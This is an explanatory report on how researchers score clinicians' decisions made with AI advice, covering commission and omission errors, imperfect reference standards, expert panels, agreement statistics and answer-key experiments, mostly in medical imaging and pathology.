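# Ground truth and verification bias in scoring human decisions made with AI advice

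## What counts as a wrong decision when a person has AI advice

Doctors, civil servants and many other professionals now make decisions with advice from a computer. Researchers who study these decisions mostly want to know how often people follow mistaken advice and how often they miss a problem that the computer also missed. People made both errors with older automated systems in aviation and monitoring work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and there is evidence of the same over-reliance, which psychologists call automation bias, when people work with AI, including in medical diagnosis.

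To count either kind of mistake, researchers need a reference standard, which is whatever they use to determine the right decision in each case. It may be a biopsy, a verdict from a group of experts, or what happened to the patient later. Reference standards are sometimes wrong and often cover only some of the cases, so a published error rate can be far too high or too low even when the researchers counted correctly. Most of the work on this problem comes from medicine.

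### A scan with a mark on it

In breast screening, a radiologist examines X-ray images of a woman's breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes software that marks suspicious-looking areas on these images. The marks only draw attention to an area, and the radiologist still has to judge what is there and decide whether to recall the woman.

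Three yes-or-no facts describe each woman's case: whether the software flagged her scan (if not, the case is "AI-silent"), whether the radiologist recalled her, and whether she had cancer. These combine in eight ways. The table gives counts for a hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer.

| AI | Radiologist | Cancer | Name | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Recalled | Yes | Correct flag followed | 72 |
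| Flagged | Recalled | No | **Commission error** | 270 |
| Flagged | Not recalled | Yes | **Wrong rejection** | 8 |
| Flagged | Not recalled | No | Wrong flag dismissed | 630 |
| Silent | Recalled | Yes | AI's miss caught | 8 |
| Silent | Recalled | No | Unprompted false alarm | 180 |
| Silent | Not recalled | Yes | **Omission error** | 12 |
| Silent | Not recalled | No | Correctly left alone | 8,820 |

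A person makes a commission error by acting on a flag that is wrong, an omission error by failing to act on a real problem that the AI did not flag, and a wrong rejection by dismissing a flag that was correct. Each has its own rate:

- Commission error rate = commission errors ÷ all wrong flags = 270 ÷ (270 + 630) = 30%
- Omission error rate = omission errors ÷ all real problems the AI missed = 12 ÷ (12 + 8) = 60%
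- Wrong rejection rate = wrong rejections ÷ all correct flags = 8 ÷ (8 + 72) = 10%

The error rate depends on the denominator. Twelve omission errors are 0.12% of all women screened, 12% of women with cancer, and 60% of women whose cancer the AI missed. Only the 60% measures how well the radiologist catches cancers that the AI misses.

All three denominators also depend on the "Cancer" column, the only one the screening clinic cannot fill in from its own records on the day. The clinic knows that the software flagged 980 women and that the radiologist recalled 530, but not which flags were wrong. The problem is worst for the double negatives, the 8,832 women whom neither the software nor the radiologist picked out. Twelve of them have cancer, but no one can identify those twelve without a further check, which programmes seldom make on such women.

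Medical studies more often report sensitivity, the share of real problems caught, and specificity, the share of problem-free cases left alone. In the invented programme, the software alone has a sensitivity of 80% (80 of 100 cancers) and a specificity of 91% (9,000 of 9,900 healthy women). The radiologist working with it also has a sensitivity of 80%, but a specificity of 95%. The two sensitivities are equal even though the radiologist disagreed with the software on 16 cancers, catching eight that it had missed and missing eight that it had found.

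Wrong rejections should be counted too, because a radiologist who ignored every flag would have a commission error rate of zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) requires tests of AI use to measure together how well people catch the AI's errors and how well they leave its correct output alone. Much of the literature uses broader terms. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. If an AI's silence counts as advice that all is well, over-reliance includes both commission and omission errors.

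Some experiments cannot measure every type of error in the table. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared respondents from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Respondents could not correct anything until the experimenters had shown them a treatment, so the study could measure commission errors but not omission errors, a limitation noted in the paper.

### Where the two kinds of error came from

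The distinction is older than modern AI. Alberdi and colleagues trace the phrase "automation bias" to Mosier and colleagues, who in 1998 reported both kinds of error among pilots in a simulated flight. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a similar monitoring task. They told the students that the automated aid was imperfect and that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it, and students with the aid made more errors than those without it.

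Omission and commission errors do not rise and fall together, which is a good reason to count them separately. Kate Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis on automation bias in medicine cites one aviation study with omission errors at 55% and no commission errors, and two others in which commission errors were more common. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that less experienced radiologists made more commission errors, while omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. The review also found that the most used measure of automation bias was agreement with incorrect AI recommendations. How far a study using that measure covers omissions depends on whether it treats a missing flag as a recommendation.

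### Why safety analysts want a rate

A count of errors describes one place and one period. From twelve missed cancers in one clinic, a planner can learn very little about a clinic with twice the patients or different software. Safety engineers therefore divide errors by opportunities for error and treat the result as a probability. Alberdi and colleagues, who come from that tradition, regard the radiologist and the software as one human-computer system and describe its dependability by the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm.

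The rates from the table combine to give the first of these. A cancer can slip through because the AI misses it and the radiologist does too, or because the AI flags it and the radiologist dismisses the flag:

share of cancers missed = (0.20 × 0.60) + (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.20

An analyst can use this to estimate how much a better tool would help. If the software caught 90% of cancers instead of 80% and the radiologist behaved exactly as before, the sum would fall to 0.15.

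That proviso is weak. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a more sensitive tool usually produces more false marks, and examining those takes time and attention away from the rest of the image. Radiologists who have learnt that an unmarked scan is usually healthy may also search it less thoroughly and want stronger evidence before recalling the woman. So the omission error rate can rise as the tool becomes more sensitive, even among people who do not particularly trust it. In their mammography study, the software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on others. A planner elsewhere can use an error rate only if it comes with an account of who the readers were and how hard the cases were.

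### Errors made with advice and errors caused by it

An omission error rate of 60% can overstate how often the AI's advice caused a radiologist to miss a cancer, because cancers that software misses are often hard to see and the radiologist might have missed several of them alone. To find out how many errors the advice caused, researchers need to know what people decide on comparable cases without it.

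In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. In each scenario, one medicine on the list was plainly dangerous for that patient and the others were safe. Some scenarios came with correct alerts and some with no alerts. In the rest, the system failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one instead. The researchers allocated scenarios to conditions at random, gave the students a drug reference to check, and told them to trust the reference over the alerts.

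| | No alerts | Wrong alerts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine missed (omission error) | 49.1% | 77.8% | 28.7 points |
| Safe medicine withheld (commission error) | 7.4% | 64.3% | 56.9 points |

Students made many omission errors with the faulty system, but they also missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines with no system at all, so only a little over a third of the omission errors in the faulty condition are attributable to the fault. For commission errors the share is nearly nine-tenths, because students seldom withheld a safe medicine unless prompted to. The students also overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of scenarios. Lyell and colleagues count these as omission errors, but in this report's terms they are wrong rejections.

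Goddard's thesis contains the best-known early attempt to pool such comparisons. She combined four health-care studies, all older than today's AI, in which some participants received wrong computer advice and others worked without it. Those with wrong advice got 231 of 427 decisions wrong (54%), against 172 of 407 (42%) for those without, a difference of about 12 percentage points. In the pooled analysis, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Roughly four in five of the errors that people made after wrong advice would therefore probably have happened anyway. Three of the four studies were about reading electrocardiograms, where doctors were often wrong unaided. The fourth tested whether nurses noticed medication errors when they worked from computer-generated or handwritten orders, a comparison that fits the definition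 of a commission error only loosely. The 26% is best read as historical evidence that the effect existed, drawn from a small group of studies of older tools.

Some recent figures lack a comparison with unaided performance. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. Wrong suggestions very likely caused much of these drops, but the drops are measured from performance with correct advice. They therefore combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures alone.

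Another approach is to ask each person for a decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. Goddard regards the switch from a right answer to a wrong one, a "negative consultation", as the clearest measure of automation bias, because it leaves out people who were wrong from the start. She found four studies that reported such switches, in 6% to 11% of cases. In one, doctors dropped a correct diagnosis in 6% of cases and gained a correct one in 12%. None of these figures comes with a control group, so some people may have changed their answers just because they were asked twice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, also favours the measure because it isolates automation bias from other errors of reasoning.

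Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, build a different eight-way table on this idea, from whether the first judgment, the AI and the final decision were each right or wrong. They argue that any measure that ignores the first judgment captures only agreement with the AI, not its influence. This is a fair criticism of simple agreement scores, though comparison with a randomised group that gets no advice, as in the prescribing experiment, can also show influence. Asking for a first judgment also has drawbacks. When the person and the AI agree from the outset, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer whether the person relied on the AI. The procedure can also change behaviour. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw the AI's suggestion before judging were more likely to go along with wrong suggestions. The method will also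 tend to miss omission errors that occur when a radiologist searches an image less carefully because the software flagged nothing, since the radiologist will already have searched the whole image unaided.

### Where the truth comes from

Every figure so far is based on the assumption that the reference standard is correct. Researchers have four main ways of obtaining one. They can write an answer key by building or choosing cases and fixing the right answers in advance, as Lyell and colleagues did. They can ask a panel of experts to rule on each case. They can order a confirmatory test, such as a biopsy, that is more conclusive than the examination the person relied on. Or they can follow people up to see whether the problem appears.

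When the standard is wrong about a case, the mistake usually affects both the numerator and the denominator of the error rate, because the standard determines which decisions count as errors and which cases offered an opportunity for one. Suppose that in the invented programme the standard wrongly labels as cancer 1% of the 9,000 healthy women whose scans the software left unmarked. That adds 90 women to the AI's supposed misses. The radiologist had correctly not recalled 88 of them, and each now counts as an omission error. The rate rises from its true value of 60% to 100 ÷ 110, or 91%. If instead the standard makes no false diagnoses but half of the 12 overlooked cancers are never detected, those six women drop out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the rate falls to 6 ÷ 14, or 43%.

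The commission error rate in the same programme would barely change, because its denominator is 900 wrong flags and only a handful of women are mislabelled. A labelling error matters more in a small experiment. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues used 12 wrong suggestions, so a single mislabelled scan would be a twelfth of the denominator. An unaided comparison group does not remove the problem. If the standard is wrong about a case and the AI is right, the advice will appear to have harmed the people who followed it.

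## Expert panels as judges of correctness

For many conditions, no single test can settle the diagnosis. Researchers often establish a reference standard for these cases by adjudication, in which several experts examine the evidence and decide whether each patient has the disease. Several experts should make fewer mistakes than one, but how many fewer depends on how the researchers run the panel and whether its members make mistakes on the same cases as the people whose decisions they are judging.

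### How a panel reaches a verdict

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies that relied on expert panels. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. The reviewers consider three or fewer a low number, because researchers convene a panel when the diagnosis is not straightforward. They suggest an odd number of experts when the panel votes.

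In nearly all the studies, the experts worked from written summaries, and only nine studies also showed them original material such as scans. A summary reflects the judgment of whoever wrote it. If it quotes the radiologist's report, part of what the panel reads is the decision it is supposed to score.

A panel member who can see the AI's output may lean towards it, and one who knows what the doctor decided may be reluctant to overrule a colleague. Blinding is meant to prevent this. Members can also sway each other, so some panels ask for individual opinions before any discussion. Among the 53 studies that described what the panel could see, 32 withheld at least one test result, usually that of the test under evaluation, and 21 showed the panel everything. Only 24 of the 81 studies reported that members first judged alone.

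The panel must then settle its disagreements. In the review, 51 studies had the panel decide together and 17 combined individual verdicts. Discussion can bring out a detail that one member overlooked, but it can also let a confident member sway the others. Some panels call in a referee, but Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that the referee's ruling is only one more expert opinion, since a different referee might have ruled the other way. A panel can also record how certain it is, as panels in 25 of the studies did, using up to six levels.

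*Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the passage between the middle ear and the throat, divided six experts into two panels of three. It withheld the results of the tests under evaluation, except for one already in routine use, and had both panels assess 20 of the same patients to check whether their diagnoses matched. In *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of fainting, three specialists reviewed only the cases that earlier diagnoses had left unsettled. A diagnosis stood if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third offered none. The specialists met in person to discuss the rest.

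Few published studies allow a reader to check all this. Bertens and colleagues found that 67 of the 81 studies omitted information another team would need to repeat the procedure.

### How often the majority is wrong

Suppose three readers independently answer yes or no on each case, and each is right 85% of the time. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or when all three are:

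(3 × 0.15² × 0.85) + 0.15³ = 0.0574 + 0.0034 = 0.0608

The panel is therefore wrong in about 6% of cases, compared with 15% for a single reader. That is a large improvement, but it may still be too inaccurate for the job. Suppose the people under study really err in 2% of their decisions, and the panel's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The panel records an error when the person is wrong and the panel is right, and also when the person is right and the panel is wrong:

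(0.02 × 0.9392) + (0.98 × 0.0608) = 0.0188 + 0.0596 = 0.0784

The recorded error rate is about 7.8%, nearly four times the true rate, and three-quarters of the recorded errors are the panel's own. More readers would help:

| Independent readers, each 85% accurate | Panel wrong | Recorded error rate (true rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 4.6% |

These gains depend on readers making mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they trained in the same tradition and are looking at the same blurred image. If three readers always made mistakes on the same cases, together they would be no more accurate than one.

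The panel's mistakes may also coincide with those of the person it is judging. When both give the same wrong answer, the study records a correct decision. For yes-or-no decisions:

recorded error rate = person's error rate + panel's error rate − (2 × share of cases where both are wrong)

| Panel's mistakes | Both wrong | Recorded error rate | Real errors among those recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the person's | 0.1% of cases | 7.8% | 1.9 points |
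| Include half of the person's errors | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1.0 point |
| Include all of the person's errors | 2.0% | 4.1% | None |

The recorded rate in the last row is closest to the true 2%, yet the panel has detected no real errors. A plausible recorded rate is therefore weak evidence that a panel is detecting real errors.

A panel that shares the AI's mistakes distorts the scores in a different way. In the previous section's invented screening programme, the software raised 900 wrong flags and 80 correct ones. The radiologist followed 270 of the wrong flags and dismissed 8 of the correct ones. Suppose the panel can see the flags and accepts half of the 270 wrong ones that she followed, since these are probably the most convincing, and a tenth of the 630 that she dismissed. It also accepts all 80 correct flags.

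| | True rate | Rate according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Commission errors | 270 ÷ 900 = 30% | 135 ÷ 702 = 19% |
| Wrong rejections | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 71 ÷ 278 = 26% |

The radiologist now seems less easily misled than she really is, and more inclined to ignore good advice. Both distortions favour the AI.

When the problem is rare, even unrelated mistakes in the standard can greatly inflate the measured omission error rate. In the same programme, a standard that wrongly found cancer in 1% of the healthy women with unmarked scans raised the rate from 60% to 91%. A panel that did so in 6% of these women would raise it to about 97%.

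### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers seldom have anything better to check a panel against, so they report how well its members agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two readers who both call almost every scan healthy will agree most of the time without looking at any of them. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

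A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three AI models sort grading criteria into types, and the models agreed 80% of the time. Given how often the models used each type, chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so kappa was (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.43, which is moderate by a common convention.

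Kappa depends heavily on how common the disease is. Two independent readers who are each right 85% of the time will agree on 74.5% of cases. If half of the patients have the disease, their kappa is 0.49. If only 1% have it, the same two readers get a kappa of about 0.04, because most of their agreement comes from calling healthy people healthy.

Cecil and Freedman (2026) report an extreme case of this kind in *Beyond Majority Vote*, where medical experts judged whether passages written by chatbots contained factual errors. Two experts judged each of 114 passages. Both found an error in 90, both found none in two, and they disagreed on 22. They agreed on 81% of passages, but Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was only 0.05, because experts who call nearly nine passages in ten erroneous would agree on about 80% of them by chance. Since the experts found errors in most of the passages,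 this set provides almost no evidence that they can tell good passages from bad ones, but the low alpha does not mean that they were guessing.

A high kappa does not show that a panel is right, because readers who share a blind spot will agree on the same wrong answer.

### Estimating each reader's own error rates

A majority vote gives every reader equal weight and takes no account of how common the problem is. Statistical models can do better on both counts. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, build on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates how often each reader makes each kind of mistake even though nobody knows the right answers. For every reader the model has a table, called a confusion matrix, of the probability of each answer given each possible truth. One reader might find 95% of cancers but also call 20% of healthy scans cancerous,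 while a stricter colleague does the reverse. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict as a first guess at the truth in each case.
2. Compare each reader's answers with these guesses to estimate that reader's error rates, and estimate how common the problem is.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that the problem is present in each case, giving more weight to the more reliable readers.
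4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The result can differ sharply from a vote. Suppose two of the three 85% readers say "cancer" and the third says "healthy". If half of all patients have cancer, the probability that this patient has it is 85%. If only 1% have cancer, the probability is about 5%, despite the majority vote. A reliable dissenter can also outweigh two poor readers. If half of patients have cancer, and two readers who are right 70% of the time say "cancer" while one who is right 98% of the time says "healthy", the probability of cancer is about 10%.

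Many users of the Dawid–Skene method take the most probable answer as the truth. Bonagiri and colleagues instead award credit in proportion to each answer's probability, mainly so that rankings of AI systems do not change when a few raters drop out. They prove that their rankings become stable as the number of cases grows, provided the model describes the raters correctly.

The simplest models assume that readers' mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed, and this assumption is the weak point of the approach. If all the readers overlook the same faint tumours, the model treats their agreement as strong evidence that there is no tumour and overestimates each reader's accuracy. More elaborate models allow for shared mistakes, but the analyst has to choose how to model them. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for use without a perfect standard, Umemneku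 Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report that models with different assumptions about shared mistakes can fit the same data well and still give different sensitivities and specificities. An analyst therefore needs outside evidence about which mistakes the readers share, because good fit is not enough to choose between the models.

### How much experts disagree in practice

Elangovan and colleagues measured how a split panel affects the scores of competent people. They used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each checked for nine kinds of finding, and took the majority judgment as the truth. Three other radiologists who had read the same images matched the majority 95% of the time when the five agreed almost completely, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

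The paper explains this with a coin-toss model. If 60% of experts favour an answer, another expert from the same profession has about a 60% chance of choosing it, and so will score about 60% however skilled the profession is. We can therefore infer little about the people being scored from a recorded error rate of 37% on such images. Some of those errors may have been real mistakes, since split cases are probably also harder, but a study with no standard beyond the vote cannot distinguish them from disagreement with the majority.

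Comparisons with AI become unreliable for the same reason. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices visible on the X-rays, the three radiologists outscored two leading AI models by more than 22 points on F1 when the panel was close to unanimous. F1 combines the share of real findings caught with the share of reported findings that are real. When the panel was split, the models scored about four points higher than the radiologists. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern for skin conditions. In one of its two datasets, dermatologists scored 92% and the AI 82% when a three-member panel was unanimous, but when all three members differed, the dermatologists scored 62% and the AI 63%. The case counts and percentages in the paper's table do not tally, so the exact figures need caution.

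The choice of panel can also reverse a conclusion. Cecil and Freedman had a mixed group of medical professionals, students and AI researchers mark errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and also ran GPT-5 as an AI judge. The human readers agreed unanimously on 1,339 passages and found only six errors in them. Scored against those passages, only 2% of the AI judge's alarms were correct. The researchers then sent disputed passages to medical experts, including many that the first readers had all accepted and only the AI judge had questioned. With the experts' verdicts added to the standard, 90% of the AI judge's alarms were correct, and individual first readers had caught only about a fifth of the errors.

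Physicians also disagree when they have explicit criteria to apply. In HealthBench, a large set of medical conversations with AI models, physicians judged whether each reply met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 94% of cases had exactly two graders, a majority vote could not settle most of those disagreements.

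Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from particular cases or from how particular physicians reacted to them, and medical specialty and the dataset's own topic labels explained almost none of it. Some of this remainder may be physicians being inconsistent with themselves. No physician graded the same case twice, but the researchers cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsies twice repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

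### When the AI helps to set the standard

Incorporation bias arises when a panel's evidence for its final ruling includes the output or decision being scored. Bertens and colleagues warn that panels may then give that evidence too much weight, which makes the test look more accurate than it is. This bias may affect Cecil and Freedman's 90% figure, because the AI judge nominated many of the passages for review and the experts read its comments before giving their final verdicts. The same judge scored lower when the researchers ran it again without sending the new alarms for review.

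Articulate Pro, a study of prostate biopsies at three hospitals in England, is an example from routine care. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) tested software that marks tissue suspicious for cancer and proposes a grade from 1 to 5 for how aggressive the cancer is. In one phase, at two of the hospitals, a pathologist diagnosed each case without the software, locked the report, and then opened the AI's output. If the AI's output differed from the locked report on whether the patient had cancer, or in most cases on the grade, the pathologist had to order further stains or ask a second pathologist, who could see both opinions. The pathologist then issued the final report.

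Seeing the AI's output and settling the differences changed 21 of 386 reports, or 5.4%. The grade changed in 19 of these. One patient's diagnosis changed from benign to low-grade cancer, and another's from benign to a suspicious but inconclusive category. Local boards of specialists judged that five of the changes, 1.3% of all cases, could have affected the patient's care.

The design provides good evidence that the AI influenced the pathologists, because it records what the same pathologist concluded about the same patient before and after seeing the AI's output. The pathologists also seem not to have simply copied the AI, since the final grade matched the AI's in 10 of the 20 changed reports that ended with a grade.

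The study by Browning and colleagues cannot show how many of the 21 changes were corrections, because the researchers did not follow patients for long-term outcomes or convene an independent panel, which would have delayed reports. Expert pathologists often differ on these grades. In a preliminary exercise, the study's own pathologists agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.63, so a second opinion could have changed some grades without anyone having made a clear mistake. In one of the 21 cases, the AI had agreed with the first pathologist, but the grade still changed after the second opinion. The 5.4% therefore reflects the combined effect of the AI and a second look, and no comparison group had a second look alone. The researchers conclude that AI can enhance diagnostic accuracy, but these changes are not enough to support that conclusion.

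The incorporation bias enters when the researchers score the AI, because they treat the final diagnosis the pathologist reached with the AI's help as the truth. If the pathologist accepts a wrong flag, the final diagnosis agrees with the flag, and the flag counts as correct. The pathologist's commission error also goes uncounted. Scoring the pathologists' final decisions against this standard would give an error rate of zero, because each decision would be compared with itself.

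The AI's measured specificity rose from 59% to 90% at one hospital and from 77% to 82% at the other when pathologists could see its output from the start, rather than only after making their own judgment. Incorporation bias would produce a rise like this, but so could chance. The earlier phase included only 65 benign cases across both hospitals, and Browning and colleagues think these small numbers are the more likely explanation.

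Even the locked first reports were not fully independent of the AI. In the case that changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had noticed the suspicious spot and considered ordering a stain, but signed the case as benign knowing that the AI's opinion would follow. Without the software, the pathologist might have ordered the stain and found the cancer.

Hiding the AI's output from the panel prevents incorporation bias, but it can also make correct decisions look wrong. If the AI finds a tiny tumour that the experts would overlook unprompted, a blinded panel will call the flag wrong, and a doctor who rightly followed it will seem to have made a commission error. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise called staged unblinding, in which the panel rules once before seeing the test result and again afterwards. Comparing the two rulings shows how much the result influenced the panel,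 but not which ruling was right. Only two of the 81 studies in their review used this method.

### Whether to average disagreement out or keep it

Most of these procedures produce one answer per case, on the assumption that disagreement is noise around a single true answer. There are good reasons for this. If experts' mistakes are independent, combining their answers removes many of them, as the three-reader example shows. Calculating an error rate also requires an answer to compare decisions with. And some disagreement has causes that researchers can fix. In a subset of HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was an open medical question.

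That last result weakens but does not rule out the idea that experts disagree mainly because medicine is uncertain. The HealthBench physicians graded replies rather than making diagnoses, and two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply handled the uncertainty well. Missing context also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that a majority vote hides that a case was borderline. His example is counting plasma cells in bone marrow, where cells range continuously from normal to abnormal and experienced specialists draw the line in different places. He would give each cell a probability instead of a single label, and would require an agreement statistic such as kappa before interpreting any claim about accuracy.

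*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examines a dataset in which dermatologists ranked the skin conditions that each photograph might show. The usual method merges these rankings with a fixed formula and takes the top condition as the truth. The researchers instead generated many merged rankings compatible with the dermatologists' answers, counted how often the same condition came out on top, and scored the AI against all of these rankings. In a large share of cases, no condition came out on top consistently, and the usual method severely overestimated the AI's performance. The new scores still varied by several percentage points depending on how reliable the analysts assumed the dermatologists to be, which the researchers deliberately left open. They also note that more or better-trained annotators can reduce labelling mistakes but cannot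 supply information that a photograph does not contain.

The strongest evidence against averaging comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. It was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm, where agreement seems to matter most. Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one prioritized immediate safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. Averaging their scores therefore produces a rating that reflects none of their views of good care. The study shows that trained experts can disagree for coherent reasons,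 though three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is.

The two positions fit different kinds of question. Whether a woman has breast cancer does not depend on radiologists' opinions, so a split panel reflects uncertainty about a fact, which better evidence could settle. Whether a reply to a suicidal person should be more directive may have no answer independent of clinical values. An error rate for such replies means little unless the researchers say whose standard they used, and a separate rate for each standard would be more informative than one rate for the average standard.

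For questions of fact, keeping the panel's probabilities shows the uncertainty but does not remove it. Suppose a perfect reader judges cases to which the panel assigns a 60% probability of cancer, and 60% of these patients do have it. Under a majority verdict of "cancer", she is marked wrong in 40% of the cases despite making no errors. Under proportional credit, she receives 0.4 of an error for each patient with cancer and 0.6 for each without, for a slightly worse average of 0.48 per case. It is safer to report results separately for cases with high and low agreement and to base comparisons mainly on the high-agreement cases, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. The resulting error rate is more trustworthy, but these cases are easier than the ones on which people most need advice.

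All of these analyses require the individual verdicts, which published datasets do not always preserve. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) describes a public collection of patients' photographs in which three dermatologists had reviewed each of 716 cases. To score one dermatologist fairly, researchers must compare that person with the other two, because including the person's own vote in the panel would inflate the score. The public files combined the three sets of diagnoses without identifying who had made each one. The researchers therefore had to reconstruct the individual opinions from the order of the confidence ratings, and they began with only the 318 cases in which all three dermatologists had considered the photographs good enough to judge.

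## Test cases with an answer key, and what a wrong key does

Researchers who use an answer key, as Lyell and colleagues did in their prescribing experiment, avoid many of the difficulties of studying real patients. They choose the cases, decide where the AI will be wrong, and score every decision participants make.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, each time deciding whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first time, they worked alone. The other three times, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI, and the researchers had made 12 of the 90 results wrong (eight false alarms and four misses). Participants also have to find such an AI believable. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues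 made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility and put the 12 wrong ones among the next 40.

### Counting the problems that nobody flagged

The great advantage of an answer key is that it covers the AI-silent cases, so researchers can count omission errors directly.

Taib and colleagues (2026) did this with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. Their 60 mammograms included 14 with a cancer that the AI had missed and 14 with a false alarm, as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. On the cancers the AI missed, the median reader's sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, so the omission error rates were 29% and 61%. Nearly half of the omission errors made with the AI would therefore probably have happened anyway. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect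 AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and more briefly with the AI. They seem to have searched less, as Alberdi and colleagues feared.

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of studies published from 2019 to 2022, found that AI missed a cancer in 0.02% to 0.12% of screening examinations, depending on how readily it flagged them. At those rates, a study in routine screening would need roughly 12,000 to 70,000 examinations to collect 14 such cases, and someone would still have to find the missed cancers.

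Even a large study can have too few AI errors to measure precisely how often they mislead people, if it leaves those errors at their natural frequency. In the randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. In 12 readings, pathologists switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. That is 0.2% of all assisted readings, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. Even if all 120 readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that 10% would run from about 6% to 17%.

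### What the laboratory changes

Researchers make both diseases and AI mistakes far more common in their test cases than they really are, so that there are enough errors to count. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies that compared radiologists with and without AI, and on average 49% of the cases had cancer. By comparison, radiologists in a large Swedish breast-screening trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* found cancer in about five or six women per thousand. AI mistakes are also frequent in test cases. Taib and colleagues' AI was wrong on 28 of 60 mammograms, and in a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026), one group of physicians received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases.

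People adapt to how common disease and AI errors are in a test. If they didn't, these frequencies would matter less, because an error rate already divides by the number of opportunities for error. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists reread 758 mammograms from routine screening in Sweden in a laboratory, first without AI and later with it. Half of the mammograms came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years.

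| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 61% | 98% |
| Laboratory, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Laboratory, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

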